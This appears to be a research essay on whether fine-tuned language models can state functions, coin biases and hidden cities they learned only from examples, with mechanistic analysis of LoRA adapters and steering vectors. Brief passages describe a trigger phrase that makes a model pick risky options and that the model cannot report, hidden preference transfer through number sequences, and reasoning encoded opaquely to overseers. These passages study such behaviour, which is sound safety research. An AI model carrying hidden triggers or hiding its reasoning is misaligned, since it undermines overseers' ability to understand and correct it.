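In one question, the researchers asked each model whether 100 flips of a coin were more likely to have given 70 heads or 80. Every model leaned towards 80, including those whose coin had a true bias of 0.7. That fits the one-state hypothesis, since those models acted as if the bias were 0.82, but a simple preference for the larger number would produce the same result. The models trained on 0.8 leaned further towards 80. Using only the strength of this preference, the researchers could tell which coin a model had learned for 22 of the 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models. The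 difference between 0.7 and 0.8 therefore measurably affected the answer probabilities but seldom changed the answer.

Another question asked each model to write the Python class for a coin, including its probability of heads. An answer counted as right if it was within 0.1 of the true value. The researchers then rescored the answers using the learned biases instead of the true ones. For the 0.8 coin, an answer had to be between 0.7 and 0.9 to count under the original scoring and above 0.87 to count under the new one. Few answers could pass both, so this should have been a good test. But the new scoring lowered GPT-3.5's result and raised GPT-4's, and it did not change the scores on the choice between 0.7 and 0.8. Treutlein and colleagues call the outcome inconclusive.

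Taken at face value, the results show that GPT-4's statements were closer to what it computed, while GPT-3.5's were closer to the coins in its training data. I would be wary of relying on this difference, because there were only eight GPT-4 models and scores were low throughout.

GPT-3.5's other answers show a clearer mismatch. It could often say which side a biased coin favoured and use this to choose between a large and a small bet. But it failed when asked whether a coin was fair or biased, even though it predicted heads over 90 percent of the time for one coin and about half the time for another. The model could still store a coin's bias in a single internal state, but it would then be using that state to answer some questions and not others.

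### Better statements without better predictions

GPT-4 did well on the questions about fair and biased coins, although it predicted the flips no better than GPT-3.5 did. It also did no better on held-out examples of the training task for Mixture of Functions or for the parity task, in which a model has to work out hidden zeros and ones from whether their sums are odd or even. On all three tasks, GPT-4 still had the higher average on the questions that went beyond the training task. It improved on GPT-3.5 on held-out examples only for the hidden cities, where its typical error in distance was about 180 kilometres, compared with about 280 for GPT-3.5.

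These averages cover every such question, including bets and other uses of the hidden value, so they don't measure definitions alone. The two models did equally well on the exact bias of a coin. The comparison also can't show much improvement in predictions on Mixture of Functions, because GPT-3.5 was already close to perfect there.

Even so, something other than accuracy on the training task must explain GPT-4's lead. If the one-state hypothesis is right, GPT-4 may be better at using a state that both models form. *Connecting the Dots* attributes part of the lead on Coins to better general reasoning, which fits this explanation. If the two-state hypothesis is right, training may have given GPT-4 a better second state. The two models may also differ in design and in how OpenAI fine-tunes them, and the fine-tuning method alone can matter a great deal, as it did for Gemma.

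### Rules learned from examples in the prompt

Researchers first compared what models predict with what they state by studying in-context learning, where the examples stay in the prompt. In *Instruction Induction*, Honovich, Shaham and colleagues (2022) gave models five examples of a task, such as making nouns plural or rewriting sentences in formal English, and asked for the instruction that the examples followed. They then gave a model that instruction without the examples and measured the share of new inputs it got right, which they called the instruction's "execution accuracy".

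Instructions from InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow requests, scored 43.6 on average over 24 tasks. Instructions that people wrote scored 66.4, and those from the original GPT-3 scored 6.5. Models could reach 80 percent or more on most of the tasks when they had five examples in the prompt and only had to produce the next output.

GPT-3 often failed without stating any rule. When asked for the instruction that turns words into their opposites, it wrote "The friend's output was:", because the prompt had presented the examples as a friend's work. The largest version of InstructGPT, which was similar in size but had much more training in answering requests, made a different kind of error. For plurals, it said to add an "s" to each word, which is right for "cat" but wrong for "child". A low score on a definition question can therefore reflect trouble following the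 request, and the blank replies about 1.75*x* may be an example of this.

The October 2026 study by Liu and colleagues comes closer to testing the two hypotheses, because it applied each model's stated rule to the same cases the model had predicted. The stated rules reversed 32 to 39 percent of the correct predictions. For Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, the rule turned 84 right answers into wrong ones and only 18 wrong answers into right ones. A rule unrelated to the labels would have reversed about half of the correct predictions, so the stated rules were related to the predictions, but only loosely.

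Ambiguous examples can't explain the mismatch. Liu and colleagues checked every rule of the permitted kinds and found that in 95 of 96 cases only one fit the examples. Asking the models to reason step by step, or to criticise and revise their first answer, didn't reliably help.

These models may still have predicted by comparing cases, without representing a rule internally. But a model can compactly represent a rule it learned in context. For tasks defined by a hidden number, *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-Based Language Models* found small sets of directions in the model's activations (low-dimensional subspaces) that correspond to the number.

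Training a model on both tasks can make it nearly as good at stating rules as at predicting labels. The smaller model that Liu and colleagues trained this way saw only rules of the form "at least so many of these conditions hold" in training. They then tested it on new kinds of rule. When a rule required all of the conditions, the model recovered 94 percent of the rules and predicted 97 percent of the labels. When a rule required any one of them, the figures were 98 and 99 percent. This model is more useful than one that predicts well and explains badly, but it makes too few errors for us to tell from its scores whether it uses one internal state for both tasks or a separate state for each.

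## The argument that training only ties a new name to a concept the model already has

We can't tell from test scores whether a fine-tuned model uses the same internal state to compute its function and to define it, or two different ones. One argument for expecting a single state is that pretraining has already built it, so fine-tuning only teaches the model which function a new name stands for.

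The argument dates from 2024, when *Connecting the Dots* was announced on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. Commenters disagreed about how surprising the result was.

### Whether the definition was a coincidence

Thane Ruthenis, one of the commenters, was struck that the model could write down a definition when nothing in the training data required one. Ruthenis wrote that this ability "appeared coincidentally" while training was building something that only predicted outputs, and took it as a clue about how the model stores the function. Training could have stored division by three in many forms, and most of them, such as a table of values, would not help the model write `x // 3`. If the model can still write it, the function is presumably built from parts that the model can also use to produce language.

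In a forum comment collected in *All of Steven Byrnes's Comments + Replies*, the researcher Steven Byrnes denied that there was any coincidence. The example was the function *x* − 176, which is on neither of the paper's two lists of functions. GPT-4 gives sensible answers to questions about *x* − 176, so something inside the model must be able to represent it. Byrnes pictured the earliest layers of the fine-tuned model reading `f(…)`, slightly later layers entering a state that we might call the idea of *x* − 176, and the remaining layers drawing inferences from that idea and producing suitable text. In this picture, fine-tuning adds only the step from `f` to the idea. The step from the idea to the written formula comes from pretraining, where it helped the model predict code and maths homework.

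The two disagreed less than this suggests. Ruthenis agreed with the general account, which implies that the function ends up in a form the model can put into words. They disagreed about what the experiment is evidence for. If training builds a new module for `f`, and the module turns out to be readable, the experiment shows something about how language models store new things. If training only links a name to an old concept, the experiment shows that GPT-3.5 has a usable concept of division, which nobody doubted, but nothing about how it stores something really new.

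### The argument, premise by premise

Spelled out, the argument needs five premises:

1. Before fine-tuning, the model can form an internal state that represents the function.
2. Whenever this state is active, the later layers can use it for many purposes, including computing outputs and writing the definition.
3. Making the codename activate this state improves the model's predictions on the training task, and even a small move in that direction helps.
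4. Training therefore strengthens the link from the codename to this state, and does so more readily than it builds something new.
5. Fine-tuning leaves the later layers' ways of using the state intact.

It follows that the fine-tuned model can define the function. Byrnes gave the substance of the first four premises and assumed the last.

The claim about small moves does most of the work. Models learn by gradient descent, which adjusts each trainable number slightly in whichever direction lowers the loss, the penalty for wrong predictions. Let *h* be the vector in the residual stream at the codename, after some early layer, and let *v* point from there towards the state for "divide by three". For a small step ε,

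L(*h* + ε*v*) ≈ L(*h*) + ε *v* · ∇L(*h*)

where ∇L(*h*) lists how steeply the loss changes with each entry of *h*. If *v* · ∇L(*h*) is negative, a small move towards the concept already improves the predictions, and training will tend to push *h* that way. Byrnes supposed that an unfamiliar codename activates every concept very slightly, so that training has something to amplify. The formula shows that the argument can do without this. A codename that activates none of them will still move towards the right one if the slope is there.

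This account also explains how a model can combine examples it never sees together in its context. Training on *f*(19) = 6 pushes the codename towards both "subtract 13" and "divide by three", but over thousands of examples only the pushes towards division keep adding up. In the Functions runs, these pushes accumulated in the weights over 1,500 training steps, each on a batch of 64 examples.

This argument holds only if the model already uses the concept when it does arithmetic. Suppose the model could talk about division by three, but the layers that compute numbers did not use its representation of that concept. Moving the codename towards that representation would then not improve the model's predictions.

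### Functions the model is unlikely to have met

GPT-3.5 must have seen division by three defined and computed many times in pretraining. To test whether the results depended on this familiarity, Treutlein and colleagues used their second set of functions, which consists of 20 functions that each add or subtract a large random constant. The models could define and invert these functions too, including *x* + 883.

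Memorising values was also a worse strategy here than in the main experiment. Inputs ran from −1999 to 1998, so the full table for 20 functions has about 80,000 entries. Training otherwise followed the same procedure, giving about 48,000 single-output examples, or 0.6 per entry. With random sampling, about 45 percent of entries (1 − e^(−0.6)) would appear at least once, so a model that had only memorised those examples would lack more than half the table. However, 14 of the functions, including *x* + 883, also appeared in longer calculations, while the other six, including *x* − 851, appeared only as single outputs.

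Byrnes said that the model need not have met the function before, since language models can discuss Gandalf as a Martian pirate, which probably nobody had written about. This seems right, but it changes what the argument claims. GPT-3.5 doesn't have a concept of *x* + 883 as it does of Paris, but it has concepts of addition and the number 883, and it can combine them. Fine-tuning then has to find the right combination, which is harder than attaching a name to one existing concept. That might be why the models struggled with 3*x* + 2, which has more parts, though all of them are familiar.

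The argument doesn't explain why the models failed to define *x* + 5, since few functions are more ordinary. Including *x* + 5 in the set of functions with large constants would help show whether the other functions in the original set caused the failure.

### A hidden city that came out as Istanbul

If fine-tuning links names to existing concepts, a model's answers should depend on which concepts it has and how strong they are. In the Locations task, each model learned five codenames, for Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. Every training example gave the distance or compass direction between two places, and nearly all paired a codenamed city with a known one at least 2,000 kilometres away. The researchers added random errors of up to 200 kilometres to the distances so that the model couldn't match them to memorised figures.

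GPT-3.5 named the hidden city 56 percent of the time. When it had to choose a common local food from five options, four of them from nearby countries, it gave the right answer an average probability of 57 percent, even though no training example mentioned food. This is easy to explain if the codename activates the concept of Paris, which would also activate whatever the model associates with Paris.

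Every prompt included an instruction that a GPS company encodes cities around the world with ID numbers, and that the assistant has access to their real names. The model therefore did not have to learn from the examples that "City 50337" was a real city.

The researchers also chose famous cities on purpose. When the hidden city was Ankara, GPT-3.5 mistook it for Istanbul, even when the training data included distances to nearby Turkish cities. It also had trouble telling Paris from a small French city. Distance alone can't explain why it confused Ankara with Istanbul, which are about 350 kilometres apart, because the models could tell Paris from London, which are about 340 kilometres apart.

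A preference for famous cities is reasonable when evidence is scarce, but here it wasn't. By Bayes' rule, the odds after seeing distances *d*₁, …, *d*ₙ are

P(Ankara | *d*₁…*d*ₙ) / P(Istanbul | *d*₁…*d*ₙ) = [P(Ankara) / P(Istanbul)] × ∏ᵢ [P(*d*ᵢ | Ankara) / P(*d*ᵢ | Istanbul)]

if the errors are independent. The first ratio favours Istanbul, perhaps by 100 to 1, but it stays the same however much data there is. The main experiment compared each hidden city with 500 known ones. If each distance favoured Ankara by a factor of only 1.1, then 500 of them would favour it by about 5 × 10²⁰. Whatever fine-tuning does, it isn't careful weighing of evidence followed by an honest report.

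The link argument better explains why the model answered Istanbul instead of Ankara. Even on the distances it was trained to predict for famous cities, GPT-3.5 was off by an average of 283 kilometres. With errors this large, Istanbul may fit the data almost as well as Ankara, so once the codename is linked to Istanbul, the more prominent city, further training would do little to change the link. It would help to know which city the model's distances fitted. If it gave correct distances from Ankara while calling the place Istanbul, a single link to "Istanbul" would not explain both.

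Even with the famous cities, the codename did not become a full synonym for the real name. The models were worse at predicting distances to cities less than 2,000 kilometres away, and to the hidden city itself, where the answer is zero. Treutlein and colleagues think the models had trouble producing distances outside the range they were trained on. If so, fine-tuning changed how the models answer distance questions as well as linking the codename to the city, and the premise that it leaves everything else intact is only roughly true.

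### Where the link could be

The simplest place to store such a link would be the codename's embedding, the vector that a model looks up for a token before its first layer runs. In their forum post, the researchers suggested that a model might learn embeddings that encode the hidden values, but they gave two reasons for thinking the full mechanism couldn't be that simple.

The models could use a codename however the text was split into tokens. Putting a space in front of a word can change its tokens, and so its embeddings. Each codename in the Functions task also consisted of three tokens, and such tokens appear in other words too, so some layer has to combine them before the model can treat them as one name. Gemma didn't need new embeddings to learn the function, since Wang and colleagues left its embeddings unchanged and it could still describe the function.

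The other reason was that models could answer reversed questions, such as which of five codenames stands for *x* + 5. The reversal curse should make such questions hard. Evans explained the curse in a 2023 talk, *Out of Context Reasoning in LLMs*, with the example of Tom Cruise and his mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer. A model may name Cruise's mother correctly but fail to name Pfeiffer's son, because learning to produce her name after his does little to make his name likely after hers. Likewise, an embedding that leads a model from `dhfsso` to *x* + 5 should not help it get from *x* + 5 to `dhfsso`.

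I think the second reason is weaker than it looks, because the reversed questions listed the codenames as options. Each codename could activate its function, and the model could then pick the codename whose function matched *x* + 5. This would require only links from names to functions. The reversed questions about cities, coins and hidden zeros and ones also had the names in the prompt. A harder test would ask for the codename of *x* + 5 without listing options. If fine-tuning builds only a link from the name to the concept, the model should usually fail this test, since no example in the Functions task trained it to produce a codename.

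When a model is asked to invert a function, the prompt already contains the codename, so the model doesn't have to recall it and can use the link in its usual direction, from name to concept. If the argument is right, models should be able to invert functions but fail to recall their codenames. The researchers found that models could invert functions, but didn't test whether they could recall codenames.

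### Functions with no name at all

Byrnes doubted that the name was important and suggested that a prompt in the right format, or perhaps any prompt, might activate the concept just as well. The Mixture of Functions task, which the researchers designed to remove the name, gives this view some support. Each hidden pair came from five functions: *x* + 5, *x* − 1, 3*x*, *x* // 2 and *x* mod 2. A training prompt gave an instruction such as "Compute the output for the given input", followed by three numbers and their outputs. In half of the prompts the numbers appeared without "x =" or "y =", so that the model couldn't use those letters in place of a name.

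GPT-3.5 still picked the hidden pair more often than its baseline tendency to choose each pair would explain, so a codename is not strictly necessary, though some other cue may be. The researchers put a training-style prompt before each question, showing three inputs with their outputs blanked out, because this improved the answers. They acknowledge that the model probably still associated what it had learned with the prompt format.

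The blanked-out prompt included the inputs 17, 93 and 88, so a model could have predicted the missing outputs and then chosen functions that would produce them. That would be closer to working out the answer during the test than to retrieving a stored concept. The models also beat the baseline when asked how many functions there were. But every run used two functions, so this kind of training may just make "2" a more likely answer.

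The weak results make some sense if the link argument is right. On the first of the three numbers, the model can't know which function applies, so the best it can do is give each possible output a probability of one half. After that, it can usually tell which function applies from the earlier outputs in the prompt. The task doesn't require the model to represent the two functions as a pair, but answering the question about the pair does.

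### Zeros and ones learned from their sums

In the Parity Learning task, eight codenames each stood for 0 or 1. GPT-3.5 was trained on 32,000 questions about whether the sum of four, five or six of them was odd or even. When then asked directly for a codename's value, it gave the correct value an average probability of 80 percent.

The concepts here are very familiar, but it isn't clear how training could find the right links. Suppose the model knows nothing about any of the variables. Then a sum that contains `HKDHS` and several others is odd with probability one half, whether `HKDHS` is 0 or 1. Linking `HKDHS` to 1 doesn't reduce the loss, so *v* · ∇L(*h*) is zero. The same is true of every other variable, so the gradient doesn't indicate which links to make. This is one reason parity is a standard example of a hard learning problem.

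The researchers drew the variables with replacement, which may have made the values easier to learn. One variable could appear twice in a sum, and two copies cancel because *X* + *X* is always even. Of the 8⁵ = 32,768 ways to draw five variables in order, 5,888, or 18 percent, leave only one variable after canceling, so the answer gives its value. If sums of four, five and six variables were equally common, nearly 2,000 training examples were like this, about 240 for each variable. A model that can cancel repeats could learn some values from these examples and work out others from sums in which it already knows the rest. GPT-3.5 may not have learned this way, but the data made it possible to learn the values gradually, as the argument requires.

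The results of this task count more heavily against the premise that fine-tuning leaves everything else unchanged. After training in which every answer was 0 or 1, the models often replied with a number when a question called for True or False. For several tests, the researchers had to add worked examples with other variables to the prompt to restore the models' original abilities.

### Why the definition still fails so often

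Evans replied in the forum thread that these explanations made sense, but that good predictions don't guarantee good definitions. This objection is serious because, if the codename activates the same concept and the later layers can already do everything with that concept, GPT-3.5 should define the function as easily as it writes `lambda x: x + 5` when a prompt tells it to add five.

A defender could say that the link between the codename and the concept is weak, or works only in some contexts. Training strengthened it where the codename came before a number in brackets, so it might fail when the definition question puts the name in the middle of an English sentence. Or the codename may give the layers for writing only part of the concept, such as "add a small number", while the exact constant reaches only the layers for arithmetic. But this second reply concedes a lot, because it abandons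 the premise that one state serves both writing and arithmetic.

A larger model might have richer concepts for a codename to link to, which would help to explain GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5. But the Llama 3 results don't fit this explanation neatly. On the parity task, the 8-billion-parameter model was better than the 70-billion-parameter model at stating the hidden values directly, but worse on some tests that required using them.

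The argument is still a good explanation of how a model can define a function without practice, but it is much less informative about how often the model will succeed. The word "only" in "training only ties a new name to a concept" is also too strong.

### Concepts built on other concepts

Ruthenis accepted that a single link of this kind is unexciting but worried about what happens when training repeats the process. Once a model has learned one implicit concept, training can use it to build another, and then use that one to build a third. The model might end up relying on concepts that appear nowhere in its training data and that seem completely alien to people. Nobody could judge whether such concepts were safe without knowing what they were, or train them away without a way to elicit them.

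Byrnes answered that we already know that training finds underlying patterns, such as "the vibe of Victorian poetry", and asked in what sense these are missing from the data. This answers the claim that the finding is new, but a pattern can be in the data without anyone having a word for it. People can name and recognise the vibe of Victorian poetry without being able to define it, and a model can imitate it on request. Many learned concepts may also be very hard to define even though they are easy to call up.

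The function experiments are weak evidence for or against the danger. GPT-3.5 was barely above the baseline at applying one newly learned function to the output of another, so its new functions were hard to combine. But that was one short round of fine-tuning on an old model, and Ruthenis was thinking of concepts accumulating over a long training run. The experiments also couldn't have found a concept that nobody can name, because the researchers chose only hidden functions they could write down and grade.

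*Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) draws a stronger conclusion from results like these. It takes several cases of out-of-context reasoning together as evidence of a gap between human and machine concepts, one that may be growing. In one case, a model passes a preference for owls to another model through number sequences that look meaningless. I find that claim hard to reconcile with the function results, because a model that writes `x // 3` has expressed exactly the concept the researchers had in mind. Owls are a human concept too, even though people can't read the numbers that carry it in that experiment.

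A related dispute from early 2025 concerned the reasoning that models write out before they answer. In *All of Thane Ruthenis's Comments + Replies*, Ruthenis suggested that a model might come to reason in a combination of familiar encodings that is simple for the model but opaque to us. Fabien Roger, who had tested how well models handle unfamiliar encodings, thought that a model without the special training could probably follow this reasoning fairly easily. He argued that an encoding is easier to learn if decoding it takes almost no new skill, so training should favour the readable ones. Ruthenis replied that understanding something is not the same as translating it fully into English, and that a translation might drop important details.

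Roger's point also applies to concepts if a new concept is useful to a model only when the model's existing layers can work with it. Training would then favour concepts close to the old ones. Ruthenis's reply applies too, because even if each concept in a stack is easy to explain in terms of the one below it, an explanation of the top one in ordinary words might be too long to be useful.

### What should be inside the model

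If fine-tuning mainly links the codename to a concept the model already has, a small change at the codename, with the rest of the model frozen, should be enough to produce both the function's outputs and its definition. The change should come in an early layer, so that later layers can use the concept. At some layer, the activity at `f` should have the same effect as the activity that the words "divide by three" produce in the original model.

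A stronger test would be to copy the activations at the codename from the fine-tuned model into the original model, which was never trained on `f`. If the argument is right, the original model should then be able to compute the function and define it, because it lacked only the link between the codename and the concept. Removing those activations from the fine-tuned model should impair both abilities. If fine-tuning had instead built a new module, copying the activations would not be enough, because the original model would also need the module's weights.

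The argument doesn't require the two states to be similar vectors, since different vectors can have the same effect on later layers. Wang and colleagues adopted much the same hypothesis for their work on Gemma. They found that the vectors they trained were very different from the obvious guess, the activations for the real function's name minus those for the codename. Vectors from separate training runs on the same function also differed considerably from one another.

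## What fine-tuning adds inside the model

If fine-tuning mainly links a codename to a concept the model already has, it should need to add very little. Researchers can check this in models with public weights by comparing activations with and without the training, or by limiting what training may change and seeing whether the model can still define its function. Wang and colleagues did both with Gemma 3 12B. They mostly used LoRA adapters, whose algebra is simple enough that we can work out by hand what an adapter can add.

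### The algebra of an adapter

A weight matrix *W* turns an input vector *x* into an output vector *Wx*. Full fine-tuning can change every entry of *W*. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves *W* frozen and trains two thin matrices, *A* and *B*, beside it. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, write the adapted layer as

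*h* = (*W* + (α/*r*) *BA*) *x*

If *W* has *d* rows and *k* columns, *A* has *r* rows and *k* columns, and *B* has *d* rows and *r* columns. The number *r* is the adapter's rank, and α is a constant that scales the addition. Training adjusts *r*(*d* + *k*) numbers instead of *dk*. For a matrix with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, this means 512,000 numbers at rank 64 and 8,000 at rank 1, compared with 16 million for the full matrix.

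At rank 1, *A* is a single row **a** and *B* is a single column **b**. The adapter then adds (**a** · *x*) **b**, where **a** · *x* is just one number. Take **a** = (1, 0, 2) and **b** = (2, −1, 1), and leave out the constant α/*r*:

| Input *x* | **a** · *x* | Vector the adapter adds |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 5, 0) | 3 | (6, −3, 3) |
| (0, 4, 1) | 2 | (4, −2, 2) |
| (−1, 2, 0) | −1 | (−2, 1, −1) |
| (2, 7, −1) | 0 | (0, 0, 0) |

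Every vector in the last column is a multiple of **b**, so the input determines only how long the added vector is and whether it points along **b** or the opposite way. *Token-Level Off-Policy Learning for Faithful Generation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) calls this conditional steering, in which *A* measures how strongly a pattern is present in the input and *B* supplies the direction to add. An adapter of rank *r* is a sum of *r* such pairs.

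If **a** · *x* is about the same at every token, a rank-1 adapter acts like a fixed steering vector. If **a** · *x* is large at a codename and close to zero everywhere else, the adapter adds its vector only where the codename appears, which would mean the weights link that name to a concept.

One direction is enough for one function, but GPT-3.5 learned 19 functions at once. A rank-1 adapter would have to represent all 19 as different multiples of the same direction. With a rank of 19 or more, each codename could have its own row in *A* and its own column in *B*.

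### One line out of 64 possible directions

Wang and colleagues put rank-64 adapters in Gemma's feed-forward blocks. A feed-forward block works on each token position separately. It expands the vector it receives, and its last matrix, the down projection, shrinks the result back to the size of the residual stream. In the one-layer runs, the researchers put an adapter only on the down projection of one block, so they could measure what the adapter added by comparing the block's output with and without it.

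The best layer was layer 2 for the function 3*x* + 2, layer 15 for a hidden city (Tokyo), and layer 22 for a task in which the model learned to prefer risky or safe options. At each of these layers, the researchers collected the added vectors at the last 20 tokens of a training example and the last 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about Admiral Nelson. They compared all 780 pairs of these 40 vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones.

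The adapter used essentially one direction, although it had room for 64. The similarity between its vectors, ignoring the sign, was almost always close to 1. It would typically have been about 0.1 if the vectors had been spread evenly over all 64 directions.

This comparison ignores the vectors' sign, and cosine similarity ignores their length, so the result shows that the added vectors lie along one line but not that they are all the same vector. To test whether a constant vector could replace the adapter, the researchers extracted a direction from the 20 vectors for the training example, either by averaging them at unit length or by taking their first principal component, the direction along which they vary most. They scaled it to the average length of the adapter's additions, removed the adapter, and added this one vector regardless of the input. In early layers, the constant vector reproduced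 much of the adapter's effect. The model could still describe 3*x* + 2, but less accurately and with more variation between runs.

An adapter trained on a function adds the same direction even to a passage about Nelson, where no codename appears. This is odd, because a link from the name should have no effect there. But Wang and colleagues describe training on one hidden function at a time, so nothing in training penalized adding the direction to other text. This fits Byrnes's suggestion that any prompt, with or without the name, might activate the concept.

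The same thing happens in many other narrowly trained models. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared 33 fine-tuned models with their originals on the first five tokens of random web text. One of them, a version of Qwen 2.5 7B, had acquired a preference for cats from training on sequences of numbers. The average difference in its activations decoded to "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". Mixing ordinary text into the training data mostly removed such traces, so they may come from training on examples that all have one thing in common. In the original experiment, no single function was common to all the examples, and a constant push towards `x // 3` would have made the model worse at the other 18. The adapter in Gemma may therefore have learned a solution that works only when there is one function to learn.

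### A vector trained at the codename

Wang and colleagues froze Gemma and trained a steering vector added at the function's codename. They started from a random vector of length 1 and adjusted it only to predict the function's outputs. The vector has a few thousand entries, while the model has 12 billion parameters. With it, the model described the function at least as well as it did with the adapters.

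This result helps to determine whether the model uses one internal state or two to compute the function and define it. Suppose that some directions at the codename affect the outputs and other, unrelated directions affect the definition. Training on outputs would move the vector only along the first set, because moving it along the second would not change the loss. The vector would then influence the definition no more than it did at its random start. Since the model could describe the function, the directions that improve its outputs must overlap with those that improve its description. This argument is only approximate, because the training algorithm, a version of Adam, rescales each entry of the gradient separately. It is still stronger evidence for a common source than any comparison of test scores, though later layers may process the two uses separately.

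However, the experiment tests only half of the link argument. The researchers' code put the vector at the codename, so the model never had to learn to recognise the name. The result shows that once something activates the concept, the frozen layers can both compute with it and describe it. It doesn't show whether ordinary fine-tuning builds a selective link from the name to the concept, and the Nelson passage suggests that it may not if the model learns only one function.

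A fixed vector can have different effects on different inputs because later layers combine it with the rest of the prompt. For example, the same vector at the codename has to produce 59 for an input of 19 and 62 for an input of 20. In another task, models learned to choose risky options only when a trigger phrase was present. A vector added at the last token of every prompt, with or without the trigger, reproduced this behaviour almost perfectly on new examples. The researchers think the vector changes what the model attends to from that token, because the trigger stopped working when they restored the original attention queries in all layers.

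But neither the vector nor the adapters enabled the model to report that it had a trigger. A vector can produce a behaviour without enabling the model to describe it, so the success with functions was not guaranteed.

### Why adapters in every layer failed

Gemma with adapters in every layer failed on functions, and it almost never named its hidden city either. Wang and colleagues suspect overfitting, which is plausible because the all-layer version had about 140 times as many trainable numbers. It adapted three matrices in every feed-forward block, while the single-layer version adapted one matrix in one block. The comparison therefore changed several things at once. Testing an adapter of rank 1 in every layer, or one of rank 64 on all three matrices of a single layer, would help to separate the effects.

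The adapter's position also matters, so overfitting can't be the whole explanation. A single adapter in a late layer is the same size as one in layer 2, but the late ones gave low accuracy on 3*x* + 2. This may be because attention has to carry information from the codename to the place where the answer begins, and few layers are left to do this after a late adapter.

Another explanation is that late layers offer an easier way to get the outputs right. A change in layer 2 can affect the answer only through dozens of frozen layers, which can already process familiar concepts. An adapter near the end can directly raise the probability of particular answer tokens. If every layer has an adapter, training can rely on the late ones. Once the outputs are right, the loss is small, so there is little pressure to learn something more general in the early layers.

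Dai and colleagues observed a similar process with new facts. After each round of training, they again copied activations between layers. The copying began to work for certain pairs of layers as soon as the model had memorised the separate facts, and with more training it worked from a wider range of layers. In some cases the range grew until the model could combine the facts without the copying, but in others it stopped growing before that point. The researchers attribute this to the loss becoming too small to change the weights any further.

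They then added a second training objective, which pulls the activations in a middle layer towards those in a deeper layer that already stores the fact. This improved accuracy on combined questions in all four models tested and nearly doubled it for Qwen2.5. If the all-layer adapters fail for the same reason, this objective should also help Gemma to define its functions, and a failure to help would count against that explanation.

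On the risk task, adapters in every layer worked about as well as an adapter in the best single layer, and Bozoukov and colleagues found the same for other learned behaviours, so adapting every layer is not harmful in general. A preference for risk may be easier to learn in a general form than a function with two exact constants.

### Different vectors for the same function

The vectors that Wang and colleagues trained hardly resembled those made by subtracting the codename's activations from the real name's, though these difference vectors also worked well in early layers. A function's trained vector was no closer to that function's difference vector than to those of other functions. Five training runs on the same function also produced vectors with little similarity to each other.

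This looks bad for the idea that training finds "the" representation of a function. However, vectors can have a low cosine similarity and still share everything that matters. Suppose that each trained vector is the sum of a useful part **u**, the same in every run, and a leftover part that the later layers ignore. In a space with thousands of dimensions, the leftovers from two runs will be almost perpendicular to each other and to **u**. If **u** has length *p* and each leftover has length *q*, the similarity of the two vectors is

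cos(*v*₁, *v*₂) ≈ *p*² / (*p*² + *q*²)

If two vectors share the same useful part, but each has a leftover three times as long that is perpendicular to the useful part and to the other leftover, their cosine similarity is 1/10. The vectors would look nearly unrelated even though they steer the model in exactly the same way.

The training procedure would preserve such leftovers. Each run started from a different random vector, and minimizing the loss doesn't remove a component that has no effect. The researchers also didn't use weight decay, a common setting that would have steadily shrunk the leftovers. How much they matter depends on how far the vectors grew from their starting length of 1, since a fixed leftover makes up less of a longer vector.

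The runs may instead have learned different vectors that lead to the same state by, say, layer 15, since a vector added at layer 2 passes through many layers before it affects the answer. Comparing the activations in later layers across runs would test this. If they converge, the model has one representation of 3*x* + 2 that different vectors can activate. If they remain different, the model has several ways to compute and describe the function rather than a single concept of it.

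### Reading the vectors as words

Researchers often use the logit lens to see what a direction means. It applies the model's final step, which turns a vector into a score for each token, to a vector from an earlier layer. For the model trained to be safe, the top ten tokens for the layer 22 vector included "cautious", "lowering" and words for "reduce" or "less" in Chinese, Japanese and Kannada, but also "clarinet". For Tokyo, the top tokens included "teger", "URI" and "engender". Wang and colleagues found no interpretable pattern for the cities and functions. Even for risk, the vectors they trained directly were harder to interpret than those they extracted from adapters.

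The scores don't distinguish meaningful words from meaningless ones. The top scores were about 0.08 for safety and 0.07 for Tokyo, so a researcher has to read the words and judge them.

Failing to read a vector with the logit lens is weak evidence about what the vector represents. The logit lens assumes that the vector is already in the format the model uses to choose its next token. That may be roughly true of a layer 22 vector that the researchers added right before the answer. It is much less likely for a layer 2 vector at a codename, which later layers still have to process and move elsewhere. A method that accounts for the later layers, such as the Jacobian lens, is better suited to this case. It is also unclear which single token should stand for 3*x* + 2.

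A more direct approach is to ask the model what it learned. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) added new words to Gemma 3 4B and trained only the embeddings of those words. For one word, the training data gave deliberately wrong answers whenever a prompt used the word to request a kind of answer. When asked to describe such answers, the model wrote that they show "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt".

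To check the descriptions, the researchers put them into prompts in place of the new word. On average over seven concepts, the trained word moved the model's behaviour 92 percent of the way from its normal style to that of the training data, and the description moved it 83 percent of the way. The descriptions were not Gemma's work alone, because another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had combined the answers to twelve questions into each one. Single words that Gemma gave as synonyms did much worse, and the first synonym moved the behaviour only 25 percent of the way.

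Many of these synonyms seem to describe the word whose embedding was the starting point for training. The embedding for short answers began as a copy of the one for "accurate", and Gemma's synonyms for it included "exact", "precise" and "accurate" itself. The embedding for answers that overuse the word "like" began as a copy of the one for "single", and its synonyms included "solitary", "lone" and "isolated". Hewitt and colleagues treat some of the odd synonyms as words with a meaning that only models share, and a few did change behaviour in surprising ways. For the rest, a simpler explanation is that the trained embedding keeps traces of its starting vector. If so, these traces can affect how the model describes the embedding without affecting the trained behaviour, which might add errors to a model's definition of a function that it computes well.

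### Why training would find a general solution

Many settings of the weights predict the training examples equally well, and most of them would not help the model give definitions, so we need to explain why gradient descent finds one that does. *Generalization or Hallucination?* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) answers a related question for a very small model. Its explanation depends on whether a matrix is trained as a whole or as the product of two factors, as in LoRA.

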